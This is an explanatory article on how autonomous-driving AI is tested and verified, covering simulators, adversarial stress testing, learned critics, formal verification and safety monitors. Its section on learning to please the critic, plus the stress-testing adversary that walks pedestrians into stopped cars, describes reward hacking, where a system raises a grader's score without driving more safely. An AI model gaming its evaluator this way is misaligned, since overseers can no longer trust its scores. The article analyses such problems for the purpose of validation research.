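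Urtasun's five drives are ordinary highway manoeuvres, such as changing lanes to let other vehicles merge. Each simulated drive must be matched to a real one, so the method is hardest to apply to crashes, where simulation is most useful. Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes a partial remedy, in which a real truck drives round a test track while software adds simulated objects to its camera and lidar data. This tests the truck's real brakes, tyres and computers, but the realism of a simulated pedestrian still depends on the software that generates it.

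In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the US vehicle safety regulator, called using simulated data to both build and validate these models "the ultimate in hubris". Koopman asked in the same article, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Waymo pointed to its crash record and said internal benchmarks showed its simulator was the most realistic yet, but it hasn't published a measurement like Waabi's. The crash record gives some indirect support to the testing of past releases, though it doesn't show how well the simulator predicts the behaviour of the next one.

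### Searching for the most likely crash

Even in a realistic simulator, most driving is uneventful, so adaptive stress testing uses an adversary to search for the most likely crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) demonstrated the method on a system that prevents aircraft collisions, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

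At each step, Koren and colleagues' adversary chooses how the pedestrians accelerate and how large the errors in the car's measurements are. It learns by trial and error to maximise a total score:

- It loses log(1 + M) points at every step before a collision, where M measures how far its choices depart from average behaviour.
- It loses nothing more if it causes a collision.
- If time runs out without a collision, it loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 times the remaining distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian.

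The crash that needs the least unusual behaviour therefore gets the highest total. The test car followed a simple rule to stop for the nearest pedestrian in the road but ignore anyone who had not yet entered the road. The adversary found this weakness and caused crashes by moving pedestrians quickly from the kerb.

An adversary can also earn a high score without finding anything useful. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report that their adversary often walked a pedestrian into a car that had already stopped, and that it kept finding the same kind of failure. They tried one score that counted a crash only if the car had broken the RSS rules for more than a set share of the drive, and another that rewarded crashes different from those already found. With the RSS condition, the adversary found cases where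 sensor errors caused the car to drive straight into a pedestrian.

Lee also describes a version that looks for situations where one system fails and another doesn't. A company could use it to search for dangers that a new release handles worse than the old one.

### From crashes to a crash rate

Adaptive stress testing finds crashes but does not estimate how often they would happen in ordinary traffic. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained an adversary that makes this estimate possible. The surrounding cars imitate recorded human driving nearly all the time, and a neural network decides when one of them should do something dangerous, such as cutting in.

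Dangerous moments are so rare that it is hard to train an adversary on them. A few steps determine whether the car crashes, and random variation in all the others obscures their effect. Feng and colleagues therefore estimated at each step whether a crash was possible within a short time, such as one second. They deleted the steps where no crash was possible and joined the rest.

In one experiment, the adversary controlled the eight nearest cars and chose among 33 actions for each of them ten times a second. The deletions removed 80.5 percent of drives entirely from the training data, and 99.3 percent of all steps. The adversary trained on what remained learned to cause more crashes, while one trained on all the data did not improve.

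An adversary makes crashes much more common than they are in real traffic, so engineers have to correct the count. They give each drive a weight:

W = P / q

P is the probability of the other cars' manoeuvres in natural traffic, and q is their probability with the adversary in control. Suppose a sudden cut-in happens in one in a million natural drives but one in 100 adversarial drives. Its weight, P/q, is then 1/10,000. If engineers run 1,000 adversarial drives, ten might include the cut-in and four of those might end in a crash. The raw crash rate would be 0.4 percent, but multiplying each crash by its weight gives a rate of four in ten million drives. This is the rate in natural traffic, where one drive in a million has such a cut-in and 40 percent of cut-ins cause a crash.

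On a simulated two-lane highway, the test car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 drives with the adversary and in 1.58 of every ten million without it. After weighting, the two crash-rate estimates agreed within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the rate to within 30 percent took 190 million drives of 400 metres each in natural traffic, but an average of only 91,000 with the adversary, about 2,100 times fewer. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests, more than 100,000 times fewer than they calculated they would need with natural traffic.

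The estimate is unbiased only if the adversary leaves some chance of every manoeuvre that could lead to a crash, because engineers cannot count a type of crash that never appears. The model of natural traffic also has to be right. If sudden cut-ins are ten times as common on real roads as in the model, the estimated rate of crashes from them will be ten times too low. Feng and colleagues checked their estimates against simulated natural traffic rather than crashes on real roads. Their adversary controlled only vehicles, and they left weather for later work.

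"It's essentially AI against AI," Feng said in an article from Tsinghua University. This method offers an answer to Koopman's question about ground truth, because the weights come from recordings of human drivers. But those recordings contain few of the rare manoeuvres that matter most.

### Keeping the adversary plausible

More recent adversaries usually start from a learned model of normal traffic and limit how far they depart from it. *SaFeR* (2026) chooses dangerous moves only from those that are likely under the traffic model. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) penalizes the adversary more as its traffic becomes less like normal traffic. *RiskFlow* (2026) steers its traffic model towards danger while the simulation runs, without retraining it.

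These adversaries can also test end-to-end models in traffic that reacts to the car. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested two such models, UniAD and VAD. Both drove well in steady traffic, but their scores fell notably when the surrounding cars became adversarial.

If a planner is ordinary code, testers can search it for failures without a learned adversary. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) read the code of Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's driving system, to learn how it switches between situations such as following a lane and turning at traffic lights. They then repeatedly altered the movements of nearby vehicles and kept the changes that brought the car closer to failure. In 20,635 tests they found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 causes. They patched four of the causes, and those problems disappeared.

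Kim and colleagues also reported that their tests exercised 63 percent of the planner's decision branches. An end-to-end model has no comparable list of branches, so it is harder to tell which kinds of behaviour the tests have missed.

### Do learned graders agree with people?

Software can easily detect a collision in simulation, but judging whether a car passed a van sensibly is harder. EPDMS, a widely used rule-based score, rates each path from 0 to 1. It takes a weighted average of scores for qualities such as progress, comfort and lane keeping, then multiplies it by penalty factors for collisions, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and running red lights.

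Fixed rules can penalise good driving. In the NAVSIM benchmark, a car gets no points for lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, even if it does so to leave room for a stopped van. Trained human drivers scored only 0.90 on the benchmark's test set.

In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to choose the better of two paths. In *DriveJudge*, by Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), a model decides from the scene which rules apply, and ordinary code then calculates the score from those rules. Suppose a car that moves over for a van scores 1 for safety, 0.9 for progress and 0 for lane keeping, with equal weights. The average is 0.63, but it rises to 0.95 if the model decides that lane keeping doesn't apply. The model can switch off any of its seven rules, including the collision check, so wrongly switching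 one off could hide a serious fault.

Song and colleagues gave graders pairs of paths, each containing the path a human driver had taken and an alternative, and tested how often the graders preferred the same path as a person. Sun and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a smaller version of that test set, without the ambiguous pairs.

| Grader | Agreement on 1,166 pairs (Song and colleagues) | Agreement on 862 pairs (Sun and colleagues) |
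|---|---|---|
| EPDMS rules | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5, without extra training | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge | Not tested | 82.8% |
| Always choosing the human driver's path | 78.2% | 70.5% |

As the last row shows, always choosing the human driver's path would have agreed with the labels more often than DriveCritic did on the larger set, although DriveCritic's input didn't identify that path. The EPDMS result understates how well the rules work in general, because Song and colleagues deliberately chose situations where rules and people tend to disagree.

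DriveCritic changed its choice in about 18 percent of pairs when Song and colleagues swapped the order of the two paths. One of the researchers labelled the whole test set, and the team didn't measure how often a second person would agree with the labels. DriveJudge's 82.8 percent would be close to the best possible result if two experts agreed on only 85 percent of pairs, but much less impressive if they agreed on 99 percent.

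Choosing the better of two paths doesn't show whether either is acceptable, so Sun and colleagues also tested whether graders could recognise unreasonable driving. They used 1,083 short clips of human drivers, 23.3 percent of which people had labelled unreasonable. DriveJudge classified up to 84 percent correctly, but a grader that approved every clip would have scored 76.7 percent. Its AUROC of 0.79 is more informative. That is well above the 0.58 for EPDMS, but it means DriveJudge would still rank a randomly chosen unreasonable clip above a reasonable one about one time in five.

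The clips also contain only human mistakes. A driving system may make mistakes that no person would, such as treating a pedestrian as part of a van, and the test doesn't show whether DriveJudge would detect them. Sun and colleagues also used DriveJudge to grade eight versions of learned planners, and it scored all of them higher than EPDMS did. They suggest that fixed rules underestimate modern planners, but an overly lenient grader would also give higher scores.

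### A model of a competent human driver

In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced ReD, short for Reference Driver, to assess whether a careful person could have avoided a particular crash, which graders of driving quality don't do. ReD simulates a careful, competent human driver in the same situation as the car. Waymo's earlier model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger, and mainly predicts when that driver would react. ReD also predicts whether the driver would brake, swerve or do both, and its simulated driver can slow down in anticipation of danger.

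ReD comes from joint research with Delft University of Technology and uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to minimise surprise. The simulated driver keeps updating its estimate of what other road users will do. If a car that seemed likely to give way keeps coming, evidence against that prediction builds up until the simulated driver takes evasive action.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025) compares the model with findings about human drivers in three situations: a vehicle braking ahead, an oncoming vehicle crossing into the lane, and a vehicle failing to give way at an intersection. All three involve other vehicles, so they give little direct evidence about how ReD handles a pedestrian stepping out from beside a van.

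A reference driver gives the company a standard that doesn't depend on a critic's ratings. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), for example, uses NIEON as the human benchmark for Waymo's driving system in reconstructions of fatal collisions. Such comparisons cover only the situations that someone chooses to simulate. Waymo has released ReD's research code under a non-commercial licence, so academics can test the model themselves.

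### Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic

In December 2025 Waymo described the foundation model that its driving system, called the Driver, shares with its Simulator and Critic. One part of the model combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. A second part, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A third part uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths for the car.

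Waymo first adapts the foundation model into three large "teacher" models, one for each role. These are too slow to run in a car or to grade hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do, a process called distillation. The students can also reproduce the teachers' mistakes.

The three systems work together in two loops. In the inner loop, the Driver practises in simulation and receives rewards or penalties, with the Simulator and Critic supplying the feedback. The outer loop starts on real roads:

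1. The Critic searches recorded drives and flags poor driving.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives for those situations.
3. The Driver trains on the alternatives.
4. The Simulator tests the new version, and the Critic verifies that the problem is fixed.
5. Waymo releases the new version if it passes the company's safety framework.

A critic that helps to train the Driver therefore also helps to decide whether the training worked.

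### Learning to please the critic

A critic's score is only an approximation of good driving. Training rewards whatever raises the score, including behaviour that exploits the critic's mistakes. Suppose a driving system can pass the van in three ways, with these invented results:

| How the car passes the van | Critic's score | Collisions per 100,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 40 km/h | 0.60 | 10 |
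| Slows to 25 km/h until it is past the van | 0.85 | 1 |
| Brakes briefly 30 metres before the van, then passes it at 40 km/h | 0.90 | 10 |

The critic learned from human drivers that braking before a van is a sign of caution, and it takes off points for delay. This works well for human driving because people who brake for a van usually stay slow until they have passed it. A driving system that tries thousands of variations will eventually find that a brief tap on the brakes earns the points for caution with little delay.

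If the same critic then grades the new version, the car's score rises from 0.60 to 0.90 while the collision rate stays the same. Testing the critic against people beforehand would not have revealed the problem, because no human drive in the test included the trick. A simple measurement not used in training, such as the car's speed as it passes the van, would reveal it immediately.

Corso and colleagues' adversary similarly exploited its score by walking pedestrians into stopped cars. *RiskStage* (2026) gives a milder example of how one measure can mislead. It trained three end-to-end models on different mixtures of ordinary and artificially dangerous scenes. In tests on recorded traffic with dangerous scenes, all three had the fewest collisions after training on dangerous scenes alone. But in closed-loop simulation, they drove best when only 25 or 50 percent of the training scenes were dangerous.

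Sun and colleagues suggest using DriveJudge as a reward for training, and Song and colleagues propose a similar use for DriveCritic. Neither team has shown that its critic would still agree with people once it is used in such training.

### Can the Critic mark the Driver's homework?

Waymo's argument that a strong Critic keeps the Driver from "grading its own homework" has some merit, because the Critic can use data from after the moment it is judging. A pedestrian whom the Driver missed may be clearly visible in the recording two seconds later. In simulation, the software can also supply the exact position of every object, so the Critic doesn't need to detect the pedestrian.

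These advantages help less with a weakness inherited from the shared foundation model. If the model rarely recognises people in wheelchairs, for example, the Simulator may seldom generate them and the Critic may miss them in every frame of a recording. The outer loop would then never start, because it depends on the Critic to flag the problem.

Waymo doesn't specify in either account whether the Critic that verifies a fix is separate from the one that supplies rewards. Using separate critics trained on different data would make it harder for the Driver to pass the final test by exploiting errors in the critic that rewarded it during training.

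Feedback from riders and the public can reveal faults that the Critic missed, and Waymo says it combines several evaluation methods with expert human judgement before each release. ReD provides another comparison, at least for avoiding crashes.

Engineers can test a critic more directly by giving it drives with known faults, such as recordings of real crashes or simulated drives in which they have disabled pedestrian detection. The share it flags is an estimate of how well it catches those faults. People can also review a random sample of the drives it approved. If they find no serious fault, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the share of approved drives with a serious fault that people would recognise.

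Engineers need to repeat these checks after the driving system has trained against the critic, because the sample will then include any tricks the system has learned. The most direct test would be to train one system with the critic and another without it, then compare how they drive on real roads. Sun and colleagues say such tests are often too costly and impractical for self-driving cars.

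## Can a neural network's driving be proved safe?

Simulation tests only the drives that engineers run, and a system that passes all of them may fail on the next. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has tried. Researchers have proved limits on the output of small steering networks and simplified image classifiers. For driving on real streets, the hardest step is defining a set of inputs that matches what a camera could record.

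### What a proof about a network covers

A proof about a neural network shows that the output stays within certain bounds for every input in a given set. The set could contain every image that differs from a recorded one by at most two brightness levels out of 255 in each pixel, and the bounds could keep the steering angle within 1 degree of straight ahead. The proof would not apply to an image outside the set.

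A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how a verifier, the program that searches for a proof, works. Each neuron applies the function ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x), with x between 0.4 and 0.6

Suppose engineers need to prove that y never exceeds 0.3. Verifiers use bound propagation, which pushes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. The simplest version is interval arithmetic:

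1. 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.2.
2. 1 − 2x also lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the second neuron's output has the same range.
3. The sum y is therefore at most 0.4.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 0.3. The true maximum is 0.2. Because 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x have opposite signs, at most one neuron can have a positive output for any given x. Interval arithmetic adds the two maximums even though no single x produces both.

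Splitting the range at 0.5 removes the error. For x between 0.4 and 0.5, the first neuron's output is always 0 and the second's is at most 0.2. For x between 0.5 and 0.6, the roles are reversed. So y is at most 0.2 in both halves, which proves the limit. A method called branch and bound automates this. It calculates a bound for a range and, if the bound isn't tight enough, splits the range and repeats the calculation on each part. If the limit were 0.15, no proof would exist, and the verifier could report the counterexample x = 0.4, where y is 0.2.

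Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. CROWN, a widely used method, replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. When z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) is at most 0.5z + 0.1. Adding the upper lines for both neurons gives 0.5(2x − 1) + 0.1 + 0.5(1 − 2x) + 0.1. The x terms cancel, leaving an upper bound of exactly 0.2 without any splitting. In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the real function accumulate from layer to layer, so verification usually requires both better bounds and splitting.

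A verifier can split on a neuron by treating positive and negative inputs to it as separate cases, so the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Two undecided neurons give four cases, 20 give about a million, and 100 give about 10³⁰. Splitting the network's inputs has the same problem. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but a small colour image of 84 by 28 pixels contains 7,056 numbers, and halving the range of each gives 2⁷⁰⁵⁶ boxes. Good verifiers rule out most cases early, but large networks with many varying inputs can still leave too many to check.

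### Steering through fog that nobody drove in

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) kept the set of cases small by describing each weather condition with a single number. They trained four networks to steer a simulated car, two for a highway and two for an arterial road with tighter corners. On each road, one network learned only in clear conditions, and the other also learned in fog, at night and in low sun. Each network used one front camera and had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons. A conventional controller held the speed at 20 mph (32 km/h).

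The proof works like this:

1. The simulator renders two images from the same camera position, one in clear conditions and one in, say, full-strength fog.
2. A number s between 0 and 1 blends them: image(s) = clear + s × (fog − clear).
3. CROWN bounds how far the steering can move from its value on the clear image. It treats the range of s in 16 separate pieces to keep the bounds tight.
4. The team averages the deviations over camera positions along the whole route and compares the worst possible average with a limit.

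The limit on steering error comes from the width of the lane, which leaves the car 67 centimetres of room on either side. A steering error of δ radians that lasts T seconds moves the car sideways by about v²T²δ/(2L), where v is its speed and L is the distance between its axles. Ghalan and colleagues set T to 1.85 seconds, based on when simulated cars began to leave the highway lane. Over that time, an error of 0.84 degrees would move the car the full 67 centimetres.

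| Road and training conditions | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Proved, stayed in lane | Not proved, left lane | Not proved, left lane |
| Highway, all four | Proved, stayed in lane | Proved, stayed in lane | Proved, stayed in lane |
| Arterial, clear only | Not proved, left lane | Not proved, left lane | Not proved, left lane |
| Arterial, all four | Not proved, stayed in lane | Not proved, stayed in lane | Proved, stayed in lane |

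The team proved the limit in five of these 12 cases, and the car stayed in its lane in all five in simulation. They also list four proofs for clear conditions, but those are trivial because the method measures changes from the clear image.

In two cases, the car drove acceptably but the proof failed. The proof has to allow the strength of the fog or darkness to change freely from one camera position to the next, and the team found patterns of change that pushed the average deviation over the limit, by 18 percent in one case and 21 percent in the other. No constant strength pushed it over. A proof therefore covers many more conditions than a test drive. The arterial route has 133 camera positions, so trying ten strengths at each would mean testing 10¹³³ combinations, but the calculation took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

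But the proofs concern an average steering deviation, and a car can leave its lane while that average stays within the limit. Errors to the left in one place can cancel errors to the right in another, and a large error in a single bend hardly affects the average. On the arterial road, the network trained only in clear conditions left its lane on every lap in full-strength fog, yet its calculated average deviation at that strength was only 69 percent of the limit. The proof failed because the deviation reached 101 percent of the limit at a strength of 0.41. Ghalan and colleagues interpret this as a failure hidden between the test cases, but a peak at a lower strength cannot explain why the car left its lane at full strength. More likely, the average missed a local error.

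The images also simplify real weather. A blend of a daylight image and a night image lit by headlights looks more like a double exposure than like dusk. The study left out rain because the simulator renders it with random variation that a blend of two images cannot represent. It also left out pedestrians, the arterial road's two intersections, control of the car's speed, and real roads.

### What current verification tools can handle

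The best verifiers can solve most of the problems that researchers set for them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual contest in which each tool must prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

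This percentage says little about the chance of verifying a real driving system, because researchers designed the problems with current tools in mind and the competing teams voted on which to include. The networks vary enormously in size:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
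| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 |
| Image generators with a distance estimator | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 |

A tool can load a network as large as VGGNet-16, but the contest included only 18 problems about it, and some of them changed a single pixel. The vision transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60 percent of their small test images correctly. The contest's version of YOLO, an object detector, replaces the main part of the network with a much smaller one and uses images of 52 by 52 pixels. By contrast, Guan and colleagues describe current driving models that combine several cameras with lidar or radar, and sometimes language. The vision-language monitor that Runwal and colleagues tested has about 50 times as many parameters as VGGNet-16.

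Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but its accuracy may drop. One classifier in the contest, trained to tolerate changes of two brightness levels per pixel, classified 84 percent of test images correctly and was proved robust on 66 percent. A classifier with the same architecture, trained to tolerate eight levels, classified 57 percent correctly and was proved robust on 35 percent. Even with networks of this kind, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 checks within 1,000 seconds each.

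A verifier can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 results from the fourth-placed tool that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winning tool. Rounding also causes errors, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while the computer running the network rounds its results.

One remedy is to have the verifier produce a proof that a simpler program can check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, built such a program and proved it sound. It relies on Farkas' lemma, the result that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives an obvious contradiction. For example, adding x ≥ 0.7 and −x ≥ −0.6 gives 0 ≥ 0.1. The weights may be hard to find, but checking them takes only simple arithmetic.

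Most of the image problems in the contest concern robustness, meaning that the network's answer stays the same when the image changes slightly. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that robustness is different from accurate perception. A detector that misses the pedestrian beside the van could be robust if it also missed her in every slightly altered image.

### Certificates that a network proposes

Engineers can also use a network to produce evidence of safety that another program verifies. A common form of evidence is a barrier function, B, which assigns a number to every state of the car, such as each combination of position and speed. It has to satisfy three conditions:

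- B is at least 0 in every starting state.
- B is negative in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is at least 0, its rate of change is at least −αB, where α is a positive constant.

B may fall quickly while it is large, but the maximum rate at which it may fall shrinks as B shrinks and reaches zero when B does. If a car starts with B at 0 or above, B therefore never becomes negative. Since B is negative in every unsafe state, the car never enters one.

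For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, people can write B by hand:

B = d − v²/(2b)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed and b is the braking strength. B is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. During full braking, d and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so B stays constant and the car remains safe.

The car in the earlier example travels at 40 km/h and can brake at 6 m/s², so it needs 10.3 metres to stop, ignoring the delay before the brakes take effect. If α is 2 per second, the car may hold its speed until it is 15.8 metres from the obstacle, where B is 5.6 metres. It must then start to slow, gently at first. Lin and colleagues explain that a barrier function can serve as both monitor and fallback, because software can calculate a command that satisfies the condition rather than only reject a bad one.

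For more complicated movements, a suitable formula may be hard to find, so researchers train a network to represent B. A separate verifier then searches all the allowed states for one that breaks a condition. If it finds one, the developers can add that state to the training data and retrain the network. Once the verifier has proved all three conditions, it no longer matters how the network learned B or how good its training data were. As in certified control, checking the evidence can be much easier than finding it.

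Engineers still have to trust the verifier, the equations that describe the car's motion and the definition of an unsafe state. The learned certificates in the 2026 contest also describe simple systems, whose states consist of two to six numbers. The state of a street with several pedestrians would have to include a position and a velocity for each of them. The car can only calculate B from its local model, so any mistakes in perception carry over to B.

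Reachability analysis and theorem proving are alternatives to barrier functions. Reachability analysis calculates every state the car could enter over the next few seconds, but the car has to repeat the calculation at each control step. Theorem proving does most of the reasoning in advance and can cover an unlimited period, so the car only has to check some arithmetic. Lin and colleagues combined the two in their racing-car monitor. They used an earlier tool, ModelPlex, which can also compare the car's observed motion with the equations in the proof. This comparison could reveal that the brakes were weaker than expected on an icy road, but not that a pedestrian was missing from the local model.

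### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs of this kind to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. For a car, the specification might include traffic rules and a ban on causing injury.

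Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that tests cannot support a strong guarantee, because a test result applies only if later conditions resemble the test. Human drivers, for example, might drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues also draw an analogy with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade.

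Dalrymple and colleagues argue that even a complicated street can be modelled, because a world model does not have to predict exactly what each person will do. It can specify a set of possible behaviours, such as every speed at which a pedestrian might step into the road, and the verifier must then show that the car is safe for all of them. They add that any approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

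They also suggest that a proof can account for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will actually be safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a car running at ten steps a second, an hour contains 36,000 steps. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 96.5 percent probability of a safe hour. A limit of one failure in a billion hours would require ε to be below about 3 in 100 trillion. Engineers would need evidence for that number, and most of it would have to come from testing, where they would face the same shortage of miles that Kalra and Paddock described.

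In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative". They argue that researchers have shifted their attention to making AI itself safe, when they should focus on using it safely, which depends on the design of the whole system.

The two positions overlap, because the verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues propose could be a kind of monitor that checks each of the network's outputs, with no proof about the network itself. For cars, the two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone can supply a model accurate enough for the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers have written such models by hand for some self-driving car controllers, in settings that were known or controllable. A city street is neither, and Bloomfield and Rushby maintain that nobody can assure the learned perception that a car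 needs there. Bloomfield and Rushby have the stronger case on present evidence, because the largest published proofs cover far simpler situations.

### Cheap proofs, missing definitions

Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and it already has. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs, with machine-checked proofs that the programs meet the specifications. The success rate was 82 percent in the programming language Dafny, 44 percent in Verus, which verifies code written in Rust, and 27 percent in Lean. On a related task in Dafny, the best result rose from 68 to 96 percent within a year. AI can also write the verifiers. Two developers used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to create vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 contest and settled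 3,108 problems, and Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for it.

A machine-checked proof is just as reliable when an AI wrote it, because the proof checker examines every step. With AI writing the proofs, companies could afford to verify far more of the conventional software in a car, including rule-based monitors, fallbacks and brake controllers. Neural networks are harder to verify. Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing one down in a general theorem prover such as Lean can crash the prover, since even small networks have tens of millions of parameters.

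Even if proofs become easier to produce, they still need a formal specification of what is to be proved. All 12,504 problems in Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark began with one. To prove that a car detects every pedestrian within 30 metres, someone would first have to define mathematically the set of all camera images that contain such a pedestrian. A proof checker could confirm that the network works on that set, but not that the set covers every pedestrian the car will meet.

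Researchers have tried several ways to define sets of images:

- **Small changes to every pixel.** These are easy to define, but Ghalan and colleagues observe that a set large enough to include a night-time version of a scene also includes images that no camera could produce.
- **Formulas from physics.** The same team tried a standard formula for fog. It matched the simulator's fog fairly well, but the steering network reacted far more strongly to it, so they abandoned it.
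- **Measured 3D scenes.** One set of problems in the contest uses detailed scans of rooms to calculate how an image changes when the camera moves. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.
- **Generative networks.** Another set uses a network that draws a vehicle ahead of the car. Its inputs are the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings, so the verifier has to deal with five unknowns instead of thousands of pixels. It can then prove that a second network estimates the distance correctly.

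Generative networks seem the most promising way to define a pedestrian, because they can vary clothing, posture and lighting together. But a proof would cover only the people the generator can depict, so engineers would have to test the generator against real images. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe specifications that use a network to recognise concepts that are hard to define. A rule against passing within a metre of a pedestrian could then be exact except for its definition of a pedestrian.

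Some monitors avoid the problem because they define an obstacle by its size and position instead of its appearance. Certified control and Perception Simplex both do this with lidar. Proofs that take little effort to produce could help most with these designs. Such a monitor can stop the car for a child already in its lane without recognising her as a child, but it cannot anticipate her stepping off the pavement.

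## How much safety does a fallible checker add?

When a driving system makes a dangerous error, the car has an accident if the monitor also fails to deal with it. The probability of this is:

P(accident) = P(error) × P(miss | error)

The bar means "given", so P(miss | error) is the share of the driving system's dangerous errors that the monitor misses, or 1 minus its coverage. The formula leaves out accidents that false alarms cause, but is otherwise true by definition. The miss rate is hard to determine because it depends on which errors the driving system makes.

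### Why engineers cannot test the monitor on its own

Suppose a driving system makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, and its monitor has a coverage of 99 percent. The car should then have one accident every million miles. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 3 million miles without an accident to show this directly with 95 percent confidence. Testing the driving system and the monitor separately seems to require much less driving. Tens of thousands of miles would give a rough error rate, and if the monitor caught all of 300 staged dangers, that would show a coverage of at least 99 percent. Engineers could then reuse the coverage figure for every later version of the driving system.

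Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this solution "illusory". A monitor might stop the car for nearly every stationary van but miss half the pedestrians who step out from beside one. Its coverage would be high with a driving system that tends to hit vans and low with one that tends to hit pedestrians. Staged dangers give the correct coverage only if they occur in the same proportions as the driving system's own errors.

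Engineers could instead test the monitor on the driving system's real errors, but they would have to drive the distance they were trying to avoid. At one error every 10,000 miles, collecting 300 errors takes 3 million miles.

### When the same scenes are hard for both

The problem is worst when the scenes that confuse the driving system also confuse the monitor. Suppose 1 scene in 1,000 is hard, perhaps because of low sun or an unusual vehicle, and the two systems have the same failure rates:

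| | Hard scenes | Other scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all scenes | 1 in 1,000 | 999 in 1,000 |
| Each system fails | 1 in 10 | 1 in a million |
| Both fail | 1 in 100 | 1 in a trillion |

Each system alone fails about once in 10,000 scenes, almost always in a hard one. Both fail together in one scene in 100,000, because one scene in 1,000 is hard and both systems fail in one in 100 of those. This is 1,000 times the rate an engineer would get by assuming that the failures were independent and multiplying the two rates, which gives one joint failure in 100 million scenes.

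The monitor handles 99.99 percent of all scenes correctly, but its coverage is only about 90 percent, because the driving system's errors come mostly from hard scenes, where the monitor also fails more often. It still prevents nine accidents in ten. This assumes that the two systems fail independently of each other within the hard scenes. If both always failed in the same scenes, the monitor would prevent no accidents.

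Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the general case. If two systems fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if the failures are independent. In the example above, ρ is only about 0.1, but even a small correlation matters when failures are rare. For two systems with the same small failure rate p, the formula gives approximately p² + ρp. When p is one in 10,000, a correlation of 0.0001 doubles the number of joint failures compared with independent failures.

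Measuring such a small correlation requires observing joint failures, which testers had hoped not to wait for. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA reached this conclusion about software that must almost never fail. They found that experiments could not justify assuming that failures are independent, and that the other arguments for independence were too weak for engineers to assume it.

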